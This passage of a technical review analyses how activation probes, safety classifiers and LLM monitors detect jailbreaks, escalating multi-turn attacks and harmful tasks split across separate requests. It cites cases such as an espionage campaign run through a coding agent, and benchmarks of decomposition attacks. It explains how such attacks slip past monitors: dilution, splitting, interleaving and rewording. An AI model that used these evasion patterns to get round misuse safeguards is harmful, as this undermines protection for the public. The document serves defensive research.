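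The two designs that take a maximum over single tokens, or over a few, catch almost every long attack but flag many ordinary prompts. Doubling the number of heads in MultiMax greatly increased its false alarms, to 82.14% of the long ordinary prompts. The threshold was set on short texts, so a separate one for long texts might remove many of these alarms. Averaging over ten tokens seems to make the score steady enough that it doesn't need a separate threshold.

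Dilution also affects the language models. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 13.42% of the long attacks, and the smaller Flash Lite missed 55.41%.

Each of these prompts hides a complete harmful request in one place within a long program, so a window of ten tokens can cover much of it. Reconstruction attacks also hide a request in a long program, but they scatter it in fragments. A miss rate of 3% on these prompts is therefore no evidence that the rolling probe would catch a reconstruction attack.

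### Escalating conversations

The attacks here are the security conversations that turn openly malicious, and the hard negatives are conversations on the same topics that never do. The last column of the table is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate. A detector that flagged conversations at random would score 0, and a perfect one would score 100.

| Detector | Misses on multi-turn attacks | False alarms on multi-turn hard negatives | Hit rate minus false alarm rate |
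|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 63.32% | 8.20% | 28 points |
| Linear, moving average with maximum | 5.41% | 75.41% | 19 points |
| Attention | 35.91% | 3.28% | 61 points |
| Selected rolling probe | 26.25% | 11.48% | 62 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 13.51% | 19.67% | 67 points |

The moving-average probe has the fewest misses but is the worst of the five by the last column, flagging three quarters of the harmless security conversations. This is probably because a conversation about security nearly always contains some short phrase that sounds like an attack, and taking the maximum picks it out.

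The mean probe has the opposite problem, since the harmless early turns lower the average. It missed 13.69% of the short attacks but 63.32% of the multi-turn ones. The selected probe's miss rate rose from 8.58% to 26.25%, while Flash's rose from the same 8.58% to only 13.51%. The comparison is rough because the requests in the two sets differ, but spreading an attack over several turns seems to hurt the probes more than the language model.

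Das and Fioretto argue that probes built for single prompts don't carry over directly to conversations. The mean probe's results fit that argument, but the nonlinear probes do better than it would lead us to expect, even though multi-turn attacks made up only about one in 80 of the training examples for which counts were published.

Most of the difference between the attention probe and the selected probe in the table may come from their thresholds. Kramár and colleagues repeated the comparison with misses weighted at 1 instead of 5, which led to stricter thresholds. The selected probe then missed 39.38% of the multi-turn attacks and flagged 1.64% of the hard negatives, close to the attention probe's 35.91% and 3.28% under the original weighting. The new weighting may also have selected a different one of the 100 trained versions, so the threshold may not be the only thing that changed. Still,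 there's little sign that the rolling windows help with escalating conversations.

The selected probe also has the lower overall error, at 2.64% against 3.53% for the attention probe. Without the component for misses on long attacks, the attention probe would have the lower error, at about 1.99% against 2.59%.

The small number of conversations also limits what can be concluded from the table. All the rates would correspond to whole numbers of conversations if there were 61 hard negatives and 259 attacks, although the paper elsewhere counts 320 attacks in the test set. With totals of 61 and 259, the selected probe raised 7 false alarms and Flash raised 12, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The selected probe missed 68 attacks and Flash missed 35, a difference that is much less likely to be due to chance.

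### Is linearity the problem?

The linear probes in this study were probably badly trained, so their low scores in the table's last column, far below those of the nonlinear probes, may not mean that linear probes are unsuited to conversations. Kramár and colleagues ran the same designs on public classification tasks, using the open model Gemma-2-9B, and their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814. An earlier study had reached 0.944 on these tasks with logistic regression, which is also linear. Kramár and colleagues attribute the difference to training settings chosen for probes with at least ten times as many parameters.

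The best nonlinear designs reached 0.975 on the public tasks. If logistic regression is the fair baseline, nonlinearity added about three points there, not sixteen. The attention probe was among the best on these tasks, where the test data resembled the training data, and the rolling version did slightly worse. This again suggests that rolling windows help mainly when texts are much longer than those in training.

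Anthropic's linear probe for Claude Sonnet 4 also did well on red-team attacks. Its training loss suited token-by-token scoring, while the moving-average probe in the Gemini study was trained with a plain mean and used the maximum only at inference. The poor multi-turn results may therefore reflect this mismatch more than a weakness of weighted sums.

No one rule for combining token scores is best for every task. McKenzie and colleagues compared several rules on "high-stakes" conversations and found that the mean, attention and softmax probes did best. A softmax probe averages the token scores but gives more weight to the high ones. The two probes that took a maximum did worse on most of the data. McKenzie and colleagues think this is because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation, while a maximum reflects only the most alarming part. The maximum probes did almost as well as the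 others on one set of medical dialogues, where particular words may have been enough to decide the label.

Their attention probe also had trouble with dilution in short texts. Its score could fall when a harmful request followed an innocent one, such as a request for a three-day holiday itinerary. Taking a maximum would help in that case, because the harm is in one sentence.

### Whether a probe beat the language models

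Kramár and colleagues tested the rolling probe with MultiMax aggregation, in which each head takes its highest-scoring token. In their main results, this probe has an overall error of 2.50%, compared with 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.04% for Flash, the lowest of all the detectors. These results contradict their statement that the probe outperforms all the language models.

The ranking depends on how heavily misses are weighted. With a weight of 1 instead of 5, the selected probe has an error of 0.88%, lower than Pro's 0.94% and Flash's 1.32%. The probe named in the claim is still slightly worse than Pro, at 0.95%. So some probes do beat the language models when misses have a low enough weight, but this is a weaker claim than the one in the text.

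The team's statistical tests don't resolve this question, because they compare probes only with other probes. They estimate how often one design would beat another if the team trained 100 new versions of each and kept the best. The selected probe beat the ordinary attention probe in more than 99.6% of these simulated comparisons, but it beat the final AlphaEvolve design in only 51%. AlphaEvolve's search also used some long prompts to score candidate designs, so the final design's good results on long texts are less independent than the selected probe's.

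The language models also had disadvantages. Each answered only yes or no, so the team couldn't adjust a threshold for them. Eight other versions of the prompt only traded misses for false alarms at about the same rate. Nobody had trained these models for the task, whereas the probes had learned from about 3,000 labelled examples.

Training can make a large difference to a text classifier too. In *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) trained one at the security company Zscaler. It condenses each turn into a short representation, then relates the turns to each other, going back to the details of a turn where necessary. On 14,038 conversations, it had an F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct, of 0.94. This was about 0.07 higher than the score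 of Claude Opus 4.7, with half the false alarm rate.

Zscaler's specialised classifier beat Opus 4.7, a much newer model than Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the company's own benchmark. A comparison between probes and prompted language models may therefore underrate text classifiers. No published test compares the Zscaler classifier and the Gemini probes on the same conversations.

### Harm that is never stated

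The multi-turn attacks in the Gemini study are synthetic, and the same experts created both the attacks and the hard negatives in the test. The 41 multi-turn attacks in the training data were the same kind. Real attackers may write differently, and real security professionals almost certainly do. The detector that Sheta and colleagues tested did much worse on real harmless conversations, and a probe could have the same problem.

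A more basic limit is that every attack ends in an openly malicious request. A probe that reads the whole conversation could succeed by detecting that request, without using anything earlier. Kramár and colleagues didn't test probes on the last turn alone, which would show how much the earlier turns contribute. They also didn't measure whether a probe could flag a conversation before the malicious request arrives.

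The results therefore concern attacks in which the attacker eventually makes a harmful request. They don't show whether a probe can recognise a conversation whose turns are each harmless but dangerous in combination. The hard negatives don't test this either, because they differ from the attacks in having no malicious request, not in how their parts combine.

Some of these designs could in principle detect such a combination. In the burglary example, where only matching keys and addresses are harmful, a mean or a single maximum fails if each token's activation reflects only one part. MultiMax can separate matching pairs from mismatched ones with two heads if the first gives a score of 1 to key 2 and address 1, the second gives a score of 1 to key 1 and address 2, and both give 0 to everything else.

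| Pair | First head's maximum | Second head's maximum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key 1, address 1 (harmful) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Key 2, address 2 (harmful) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Key 1, address 2 (harmless) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Key 2, address 1 (harmless) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A threshold of 1.5 separates the harmful pairs from the harmless ones. In a mixed pair, both parts activate the same head, and taking the maximum counts them only once. The probe can therefore relate two distant parts of a conversation even if the model hasn't. It would have to learn these pairs from training data that contains both matching and mixed pairs, and the Gemini data was not built to include them.

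## Harmful tasks split across separate requests

In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign in which attackers used its coding agent, Claude Code, to hack into computer systems. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which targeted roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The attackers' software divided each intrusion into small technical tasks that "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation" and gave them to separate instances of Claude. It kept track of the overall attack and collected the results across sessions.

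Besides splitting up the work, the attackers claimed to work for security companies that were running defensive tests. Some of the tasks, such as extracting password data from a database, would look suspicious without that story, so a monitor of single sessions might have caught parts of the campaign. According to Anthropic, the activity was eventually detected because it was sustained. At its peak it involved thousands of requests, at a rate of several operations per second. This is the company's own account of its safeguards, and it doesn't say which system detected the activity.

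OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025) describes a case of job fraud that involved more ordinary requests. People whose behaviour matched schemes attributed to North Korea used ChatGPT to write résumés, answer application questions and complete coding assignments for remote jobs. Honest applicants ask for the same help every day, so a detector that sees one such request has almost no evidence of fraud. Other requests stood out more, such as questions about making a company laptop appear to be in a different place. OpenAI notes that using AI at every step also exposed the group, because OpenAI could observe the whole workflow.

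### The covert-misuse benchmark

To measure how much splitting helps an attacker, researchers need tasks that a strong model refuses and that the attacker can't do alone. Brown and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, into more dangerous ones. They kept a question only if three strong models agreed on the answer, a Claude Sonnet model refused it, and weaker open models got it wrong in at least four of five runs. Of 4,800 candidates, 4,042 passed the agreement filter, 1,227 then passed the refusal filter, and 50 biology questions remained after the last filter. An appendix describes rounds that add up to 7,500 candidates, so the starting number is uncertain. No expert checked the answers, and GPT-4.1 was one of the three models that had to agree.

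The attacker was Qwen2.5-7B, a weak open model. Brown and colleagues also tested an improved attack with more sub-tasks and extra training for the model that splits the task. The table gives the share of questions answered correctly, with refusals counted as wrong.

| Target model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Decomposition | Improved decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 45.3% | 50.6% |
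| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 41.6% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 52.0% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 79.3% | 82.0% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's direct score is low partly because its refusals were used to help select the questions. GPT-5 was not used in the selection, so its jump from 1.3% to about half is more informative, but that jump still overstates how much help the attacker gets. Guessing among the four options would get about 25% right, and the weak model does roughly that well alone. GPT-5 added between 20 and 26 percentage points over guessing. With only 50 questions, a different selection could easily move a rate near 50% by seven points.

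Decomposition clearly outperformed jailbreaks on GPT-5, but it only matched the best jailbreak on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and did worse on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gain seems to come from getting past refusals. On ordinary WMDP questions, which models answer without refusing, splitting the question gave worse results than asking it directly.

Not all of the sub-tasks looked harmless. GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 42.0%. The attack still worked because the weak model can often manage with only some of the answers. But if a model declines half of the sub-tasks, many of them probably contain something a detector could use, even if it is only the topic.

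### A plot of activations

Brown and colleagues also plotted the activations of Llama-3-8B for several kinds of prompt. Jailbreak prompts lay near the refused questions, while most sub-tasks lay near the harmless WMDP questions. The pieces looked more harmless when the attacker split a question into more of them.

The plot doesn't show that a probe must fail on these sub-tasks. Brown and colleagues made it with UMAP, a method that arranges high-dimensional points on a flat map so that close neighbours stay close. A linear probe can use a difference that has almost no effect on which points are neighbours, and such a difference may not appear on the map.

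Suppose activations have 4,096 entries, each varying independently with a standard deviation of 1, and that harmful and harmless sub-tasks differ in only one entry, by 4 on average. A linear probe that reads this entry has an AUROC of 0.998. But two activations are typically 90.5 apart if they come from the same group and 90.6 apart if they come from different groups. Individual distances vary by about 1, so each point's nearest neighbours would be a nearly random mix of both groups, and the map would show one cloud. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so these numbers only illustrate how a map can fail to show a signal that a probe can use.

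The plot also compares sub-tasks with whole WMDP questions. A monitor has to distinguish the sub-tasks of a harmful project from those of a harmless one, and the two kinds may differ in ways this comparison doesn't show. Fitting a probe to the activations would have tested this directly, but Brown and colleagues used text classifiers for their detection experiments.

### Text classifiers on single requests and on a user's record

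The harmful cases in these experiments were sub-tasks of the refused questions, and the harmless ones were sub-tasks of WMDP questions. Both sets cover hazardous subjects, so a detector can't do well just by recognising dangerous biology. The text classifier was Llama Guard 3.

| Llama Guard 3 | AUROC on jailbreaks | AUROC on sub-tasks |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Fine-tuned on 20% of the prompts | 0.89 | 0.76 |

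Fine-tuning helped considerably, but the training and test attacks came from the same source. If sub-tasks of one question appeared in both sets, the classifier may also have learned to recognise particular questions.

An AUROC of 0.76, taken at face value, means that the two kinds of sub-task are far from identical. Their total variation distance must be at least 0.31, by the bound on single-request detectors given earlier. Brown and colleagues' word "impossibility" is therefore too strong for their data. The classifier would still be of little use for blocking single requests, because at this level of overlap a low false alarm rate usually means many misses.

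Their defence scores every request with the fine-tuned Llama Guard and stores each user's 30 most suspicious requests in a buffer. Whenever a new request arrives, a language model classifies the user as harmful or harmless based on all the stored requests together. The service refuses further requests from users classified as harmful. A simpler defence that checks only the latest requests loses earlier evidence when many harmless requests follow it.

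Brown and colleagues tested the buffer on simulated users with 10 to 400 earlier requests. When the fine-tuned Llama Guard read the buffer, AUROC rose from 0.76 on single requests to 0.79 on users. With Llama-3-70B, a larger general-purpose model, it rose from 0.71 to 0.86. The larger model started lower but gained five times as much, which suggests that reading 30 requests together takes a skill that a specialised classifier may lack. All these figures come from text classifiers and don't directly measure how well probes perform.

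### Adding up weak scores

A detector that does only slightly better than guessing on one request can become useful over many. Suppose the scores of harmless requests follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of attack requests follow the same distribution with mean d. The difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of √2, so

AUROC = Φ(d / √2),

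where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. An AUROC of 0.60, like that of the unmodified Llama Guard, corresponds to d = 0.36.

Now add up the scores of n requests from one user. If a share f of an attacker's requests belongs to the attack, the average total is f·n·d higher than an honest user's. The standard deviation of the total grows only to √n, provided the scores are independent. Dividing by √n gives

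AUROC over n requests = Φ(f · √n · d / √2).

| Requests in the record | All belong to the attack | One in ten belongs to the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| 30 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

If all 30 requests belong to the attack, combining them raises the AUROC from 0.60 for a single request to 0.92. If only three of the 30 do, the AUROC is about 0.56, lower than for a single attack request. The signal grows with the square root of the number of requests but falls in direct proportion to the attack's share of them, so if the attack is diluted tenfold, the record must be a hundred times as long for the monitor to detect it equally well.

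Even with an AUROC of 0.92, the summed score would catch only 36% of attackers at a false alarm rate of 1%. Scoring a single request, with an AUROC of 0.60, would catch 2.5% at the same rate.

The gains in practice will be smaller, mainly because one person's requests aren't independent. A virologist asks about viruses all year, and a detector that gives one of those questions a slightly high score will probably do the same for the rest. If the scores of one user's requests have a correlation of 0.1 with each other, the AUROC over 30 requests is 0.76 instead of 0.92. It can never exceed 0.79, however many requests are included, because averaging more of them reduces the random variation between requests but not the effect of the user's usual subject.

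Adding scores also ignores whether the requests fit together. Thirty mildly suspicious questions about unrelated matters get the same total as 30 that make up one plan. This is the same problem as in the keys and addresses example, but spread over several sessions. A language model that reads the stored requests side by side can at least check whether they fit together.

The buffer results are well below the idealised calculation. With a starting AUROC of 0.76, 30 independent attack requests would give an AUROC above 0.999, but the fine-tuned Llama Guard reached 0.79. Dilution and the classifier's limited ability to assess 30 prompts at once are likelier causes than correlation between requests, which is probably not the main reason because Brown and colleagues assembled each simulated user's record by sampling.

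Keeping the most suspicious requests counteracts dilution. Suppose a user has sent 300 requests, 30 of which belong to an attack, and the scores are normally distributed with an AUROC of 0.76. A random selection of 30 would contain three attack requests on average, but the 30 with the highest scores would contain about ten. The reader then gets about a third of the attack, along with about 20 harmless requests that also scored high.

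### Monitors that read the sub-tasks in one context

Detection is much easier when the sub-tasks arrive in a single context. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025) introduces DecomposedHarm, a collection of 4,634 tasks for AI agents, image generators and question-answering systems, each with a version split into harmless-looking parts. The split versions succeeded 87% of the time on average against GPT-4o. The proposed defence is a small language model that judges all the requests so far each time a new one arrives. With a carefully written prompt, it had a defence success rate of 93%, better than Llama Guard 4 and the larger reasoning model o3-mini, at a tenth of the cost.

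Pramod and colleagues extended the agent tasks from this collection into full conversations in which an agent carries out the requests with simulated tools. Each task had three to thirteen requests, typically seven. A monitor that read the whole conversation reached an AUROC of 0.96 and caught 96% of attacks at a 10% false alarm rate. A monitor that read only the agent's latest message still reached an AUROC of 0.90 and caught 78% of attacks.

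Much of the evidence must therefore be visible in single messages. The single-message monitor judges the agent's actions, and sending a phishing email is clearer evidence of misuse than asking how email works. Each message also gives a monitor another chance to detect the attack. The history adds some evidence, but these tasks are a much easier test than the biology sub-tasks on which Llama Guard scored 0.60.

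A monitor can also catch an attack without identifying when it becomes harmful. The monitor with the full history placed its first flag within the harmful part of the task in only 17% of attacks, and most of its other flags came too early. An early flag is useful if the monitor has detected the harmful aim, but a flag on a preparatory step may only reflect a dangerous-sounding subject. Pramod and colleagues tested this with copies of the attacks in which the agent refuses at the first harmful step. When told to judge only the agent's actions, most models still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies.

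Text classifiers rarely flag the parts of a harmful task when they see each part without its context. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) splits 253 harmful agent tasks into an average of six sub-tasks each and gives every sub-task separately to three safety classifiers. All three labelled about 97% of the sub-tasks as harmless. If each sub-task had an independent 3% chance of being flagged, about one attack in six would trigger at least one flag. That detection rate would be of some use if the classifiers almost never flagged ordinary requests, but if they also flagged about 3% of those, it would be no better than chance.

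### Grouping requests by content

Some services can't reliably tell which requests come from the same person. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that ignores accounts and searches all incoming traffic for requests that seem to serve the same harmful aim.

The difficulty is that the parts of one plan may have little in common. In one of their examples, an arson plan becomes questions about circuits, old wiring and electrical cords. A plan could equally combine chemistry with shopping. Ordinary measures of text similarity group requests by subject, so Sun and colleagues trained a small language model to group them by aim. It turns each request into a vector zᵢ of length 1. For a harmful part i, the training loss is

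Lᵢ = −(1/|P(i)|) Σₚ ln [ exp(zᵢ·zₚ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zᵢ·zⱼ/τ) ].

Here P(i) is the set of part i's partners, meaning the other texts in the training batch with the same harmful aim. The index p runs over that set, j runs over every text in the batch except i, and τ is a temperature setting. The loss is small when the vector for part i points in nearly the same direction as its partners' vectors and away from all the others. For example, with τ = 0.1, one partner and one harmless request, the loss is about 0.0003 if the similarity is 0.9 to the partner and 0.1 to the harmless request, and about 8 if those values are swapped.

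Harmless requests appear only in the sum in the denominator, so training pushes harmful parts away from them but never pulls harmless requests together. Pulling them together could squeeze all ordinary traffic into a small region near the attacks. The training data also includes each complete harmful request, which gives its parts a common point to gather around. Leaving out the complete requests made the detector substantially worse.

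When a request arrives, TwinGate works in two stages:

1. A second, unmodified language model checks whether the request closely repeats an earlier one. If it does, TwinGate reuses the earlier decision.
2. Otherwise, TwinGate compares the request's vector z with those of all earlier requests. It blocks the request if the highest similarity passes a threshold.

Without the first stage, two people who asked the same popular question could look like accomplices.

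Sun and colleagues tested TwinGate on traffic drawn from a collection of 3.62 million requests. It blocked at least one part of 77% of the attacks, with a false alarm rate below 0.2% per request. In a test with one attack per aim, the first block came on average at the attacker's second or third request. Requiring two similar earlier requests lowered the share of attacks caught to 73%, and requiring three lowered it to 51%.

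A sequential monitor with a fixed window had a false alarm rate above 10% on the same traffic, nearly a hundred times TwinGate's when both caught the same share of attacks. The window here was filled with requests from many unrelated people, a setting the monitor wasn't designed for, so this doesn't contradict the good results on DecomposedHarm.

The 0.2% false alarm rate also calls for caution. At that rate, a service with a million harmless requests a day would wrongly block 2,000 of them. The harmless requests in the test also came from general collections of instructions, while the attacks came from lists of harmful requests. Sun and colleagues had the same models split both kinds of task, so the style of the splitting shouldn't give the attacks away, but the subject still could. Electricians and worried homeowners also ask about old wiring, and if two of them asked different questions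 on the same day, TwinGate might flag them as one arsonist. A test with many such people would measure its false alarms better.

All stateful defences depend on linking the requests that serve one aim. Activations can't supply a missing link, because they are computed from the requests, and *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* argues that nothing computed from the requests reveals who combines the answers.

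### How a probe could contribute

No published study appears to have tested an activation probe on the sub-tasks of a harmful project sent in separate sessions. Das and Fioretto came closest. Their probe detected split-up requests with over 90% accuracy, but the attacker asked all the questions in one conversation.

*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) provides indirect evidence. It tests probes on 70 pairs of requests, each pairing a harmful request with a legitimate one about the same material. The probes, trained on broader data, separated plainly harmful requests from plainly harmless ones well, but their scores for the harmful and legitimate requests in the pairs overlapped. A harmful request could score higher than its own partner but lower than the legitimate request in another pair. For example, if the harmful and legitimate requests scored 5 and 3 in one pair and 2 and 0 in another, the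 probe would rank both pairs correctly, but any threshold that caught both harmful requests would also flag the legitimate one that scored 3.

Each harmful request in these pairs is harmful by itself. Sub-tasks are meant to lack even that, so a probe trained on openly harmful requests will probably do worse on them. A better approach would be to train on sub-tasks and label each one by the project it came from. Many labels would then look wrong, since the same question can come from a harmful project or a harmless one. That isn't a flaw if the scores are to be added up. With equal numbers of both kinds in the training data, binary cross-entropy pushes the probe's logit for a request of type r towards

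ln [P(r) / Q(r)],

where P(r) and Q(r) are the shares of such requests among attackers and ordinary users. If requests are independent, the sum of these logits is the best possible score for deciding whether a whole record comes from an attacker.

In the earlier example with four types of request, an openly suspicious request has a logit of ln(10/1) = 2.30, a request for help with a fault has 0.27, and a request for routine code has 0.15. A user who sends one suspicious request, three about faults and two for routine code has a total of 3.43. An attacker is about 31 times as likely as an ordinary user to produce this record. But if one user in 10,000 is an attacker, the chance that this user is one is still only about 0.3%, so the total could justify a closer check but not a ban.

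A plain sum also lets a long harmless history hide a recent attack. One remedy is the cumulative sum chart, a method from industrial quality control. With zₜ as the logit of the latest request and k as a fixed allowance, the running score is

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k).

With k = 1 and logits of 0, 0, 0, 2, 2 and 2, the score stays at 0 for three requests and then climbs to 1, 2 and 3. The result is the same however many harmless requests come before the attack. But if attack requests alternate with harmless ones, the logits are 2, 0, 2, 0 and the score never rises above 1. The method therefore helps against attacks that come in a burst, but not against attacks mixed evenly into other traffic.

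The main advantage of a probe here is that it takes little compute, so the service could score every request from every user. It could store one number per request and run a language model only on accounts whose running score passes a threshold. The language model would need the text of the requests, so the service would have to keep the most suspicious ones, as in Brown and colleagues' buffer, but it would select them with the probe instead of Llama Guard.

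Companies may already be moving in this direction. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, then expanded its "probe detections" (presumably activation probes) to cover high-risk patterns of behaviour it had found.

None of these designs lets the probe relate one request to another. For that, the service would have to put a user's most suspicious requests into one prompt and run the model again, so that the probe could read activations that can reflect all of them. This requires an extra pass through the model, but only for the accounts that the first scores flag. It might not work without further instructions, because the model can answer a list of questions without relating them. Asking the model what someone could do with all the answers would make it more likely to combine them, and the probe could be trained on the activations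 from that task.

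## Combinations the probe was not trained on

Attackers use attacks that aren't in a probe's training data, so researchers also test probes on "unseen" attacks. An attack can be unseen in three ways. The topic can be new while the attack strategy is familiar, as when a probe trained on escalating conversations about hacking is tested on one about fraud. The strategy can be new, as when the same probe is tested on a request scattered through a computer program. Or only the combination can be new, as when the training data includes part A and part B, each combined with other parts, but never the two together.

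How a probe handles new pairings matters most for composed misuse, because the harm comes from combining the parts. A thousand first parts and a thousand second parts make a million possible pairs, far more than a training set could practically include.

### Holding out whole datasets

Researchers often test a probe on a random sample of the data they collected for training. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) shows how much this can overstate the probe's performance. Fomin, of the security company Zenity, trained linear probes on about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. The attacks included plain harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in an email or other material that an AI agent reads).

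For the ordinary test, Fomin split the pooled prompts at random into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, giving each part a turn as the test set. For the harder test, called leave-one-dataset-out, Fomin removed a whole dataset from training, tested on it, and repeated this for every dataset. The AUROCs were:

| Model | Random split | Whole dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
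| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

On Llama, the chance of ranking an attack below a harmless prompt rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

A probe can do well on a random split by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. Six of the datasets contained only attacks and five contained only harmless prompts, so any clue to the dataset, such as the layout of an email, was also a clue to the label. A classifier trained to identify a prompt's dataset from its activation was 89% accurate on Llama.

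Some of the drop may come from the way Fomin calculated the AUROC. Fomin pooled the held-out scores from separately trained probes and ranked them together. If one probe gives every prompt a slightly high score, the pooled AUROC falls even when that probe separates its own test cases well. Fomin also found that the best threshold varied widely between held-out datasets. But a service can't choose the right threshold for an attack it has never seen, so this part of the drop would matter in practice too.

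Results for single datasets varied widely. The Llama probe caught 99% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a collection of prompt injections, but only 43% of those in HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. The probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of the InjecAgent attacks.

Fomin tried seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight, and the best raised accuracy by 0.7 points. Removing the 16 directions that best identified the dataset lowered accuracy by 1.75 points, which suggests that these directions also carry some information about attacks. A nonlinear probe on Llama did no better than the linear one, with an AUROC of 0.841 and slightly lower accuracy.

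Leave-one-dataset-out testing can change the topic, the format and the strategy all at once. To get closer to a new strategy, Fomin also held out whole categories of attack:

| Category | Caught, one dataset held out | Caught, whole category held out |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Prompt injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |

For jailbreaks and prompt injections, training on other datasets from the same category hardly helped. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from prompts from a new source, even when the strategy is familiar. The jailbreak result is less clear because several mixed datasets containing jailbreaks seem to have stayed in the training data.

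### Wording and trigger words

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, investigated which cues probes rely on instead of harmfulness. They trained simple classifiers as probes on the activation at the prompt's last token, using one collection of harmful requests and one of harmless instructions. The probes were over 98% accurate on random splits. When tested on other collections of harmful requests, the Llama-3.1-8B probes detected 7.5% to 29% of HarmBench and 15% to 42% of AdvBench.

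These were all plain requests, so the strategy was familiar and only the topics and wording were new. Fomin's probe for the same model caught 91% of AdvBench and 43% of HarmBench after training on many more datasets. The two probes differ in other ways, but varied training data probably explains much of the improvement.

To separate wording from harm, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". GPT-4o then reworded these harmless versions to change their sentence structure. The table shows the share that a Llama-3.1-8B probe classified correctly.

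| Test prompts | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original test set | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Harmless content, original sentence structure | 20.6% | 21.0% |
| Harmless content, reworded | 96.0% | 98.0% |

The probe flagged about four in five harmless requests that had the same structure as harmful ones. Single words also caused false alarms. On a set of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process, the probes had false alarm rates between 40% and 80%.

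The recovery after rewording is weaker evidence than it looks that the probes can tell harmless prompts from harmful ones. These probes also passed most harmful requests from unfamiliar collections, so they may classify almost anything unfamiliar as harmless, including the reworded prompts. Rewording the harmful originals in the same way would help to test this.

Wang and colleagues argue that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing. A small neural network trained on the same activations made similar mistakes, even though the language models classified at least 96.5% of the prompts correctly when asked directly. But a simpler explanation is that the training data let the probe do well without using any information about harm, since a classifier that only counts words and short phrases was usually more than 95% accurate on random splits. Hard negatives with the same wording as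 the attacks would have made that shortcut useless. The experiment therefore shows only what happens when a probe is trained without them.

A probe that relies on these shortcuts would be especially likely to miss composed misuse, whose parts often lack both the trigger words and the blunt phrasing of a harmful request.

### From one attack method to another

*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* provides a better test of new strategies, because its harm directions all come from the same harmful and harmless goals and differ only in the attack method (Crescendo, ActorAttack or X-Teaming). Husieva and Alvarez took a direction from the final turns of one method's conversations and tested it on conversations from all three methods.

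To make the test goals differ from the training goals, they also measured how similar the texts were and kept only harmful and harmless goals below the median. A test on the same method therefore uses new topics with a familiar method, while a test on another method changes both the topics and the method.

Directions generally worked best on the attack method they came from, most clearly for Crescendo and ActorAttack. They still worked moderately well on other methods, although transfer to and from X-Teaming was weaker. Cosine similarities between the directions were low to moderate. The Crescendo and ActorAttack directions were the most similar, while the X-Teaming direction was closer to perpendicular to both.

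Two directions can both detect harm while pointing in quite different ways if they share a component. Suppose attacks by method A differ from harmless conversations by 2 in an entry of the activation that all attacks affect, and by 5 in an entry that only method A affects. Method B has the same shared difference and its own separate entry. The two harm directions are then

v_A = (2, 5, 0) and v_B = (2, 0, 5),

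with a cosine similarity of 4/29, or about 0.14. If each entry also varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, the direction from method A detects method B's attacks with

AUROC = Φ( v_A·v_B / (√2 |v_A|) ) = Φ(0.53) = 0.70,

where |v_A| is the length of v_A. On its own method, the same direction has an AUROC above 0.999. Most of that near-perfect score comes from a feature of method A that is no help against any other attack.

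Training on more methods helps because the features specific to each one shrink in the average, while the shared component stays the same size. In this example, the AUROC on a method absent from training would be:

| Training data | AUROC on a new method |
|---|---|
| One method | 0.70 |
| Two methods | 0.76 |
| Ten methods | 0.87 |
| Shared component alone | 0.92 |

The size of the shared component sets the ceiling in the last row. If two methods shared no component, the direction learned from one would not help detect the other, however many examples the developer collected.

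Husieva and Alvarez suggest that attack methods use different directions within a broader "harmfulness subspace". Their results fit that description, but the harmless test goals were mostly everyday questions, so the component these directions share could also reflect sensitive subject matter.

### Separating a request's goal from its framing

One remedy for a probe that confuses harm with a request's framing is to separate the two. Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) try this in *Hiding in Plain Text* on jailbreaks that present a harmful goal as part of a film script, a security test or some other story. They had GPT-4.1 write many prompts that combined the same goal with different framings, and the same framing with different goals.

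A small network then learns to turn each activation into two vectors, one for the prompt's goal and one for its framing. Training pulls together the goal vectors of prompts that share a goal and the framing vectors of prompts that share a framing. It also penalizes overlap in the information the two vectors carry, and another network learns to reconstruct the original activation from both.

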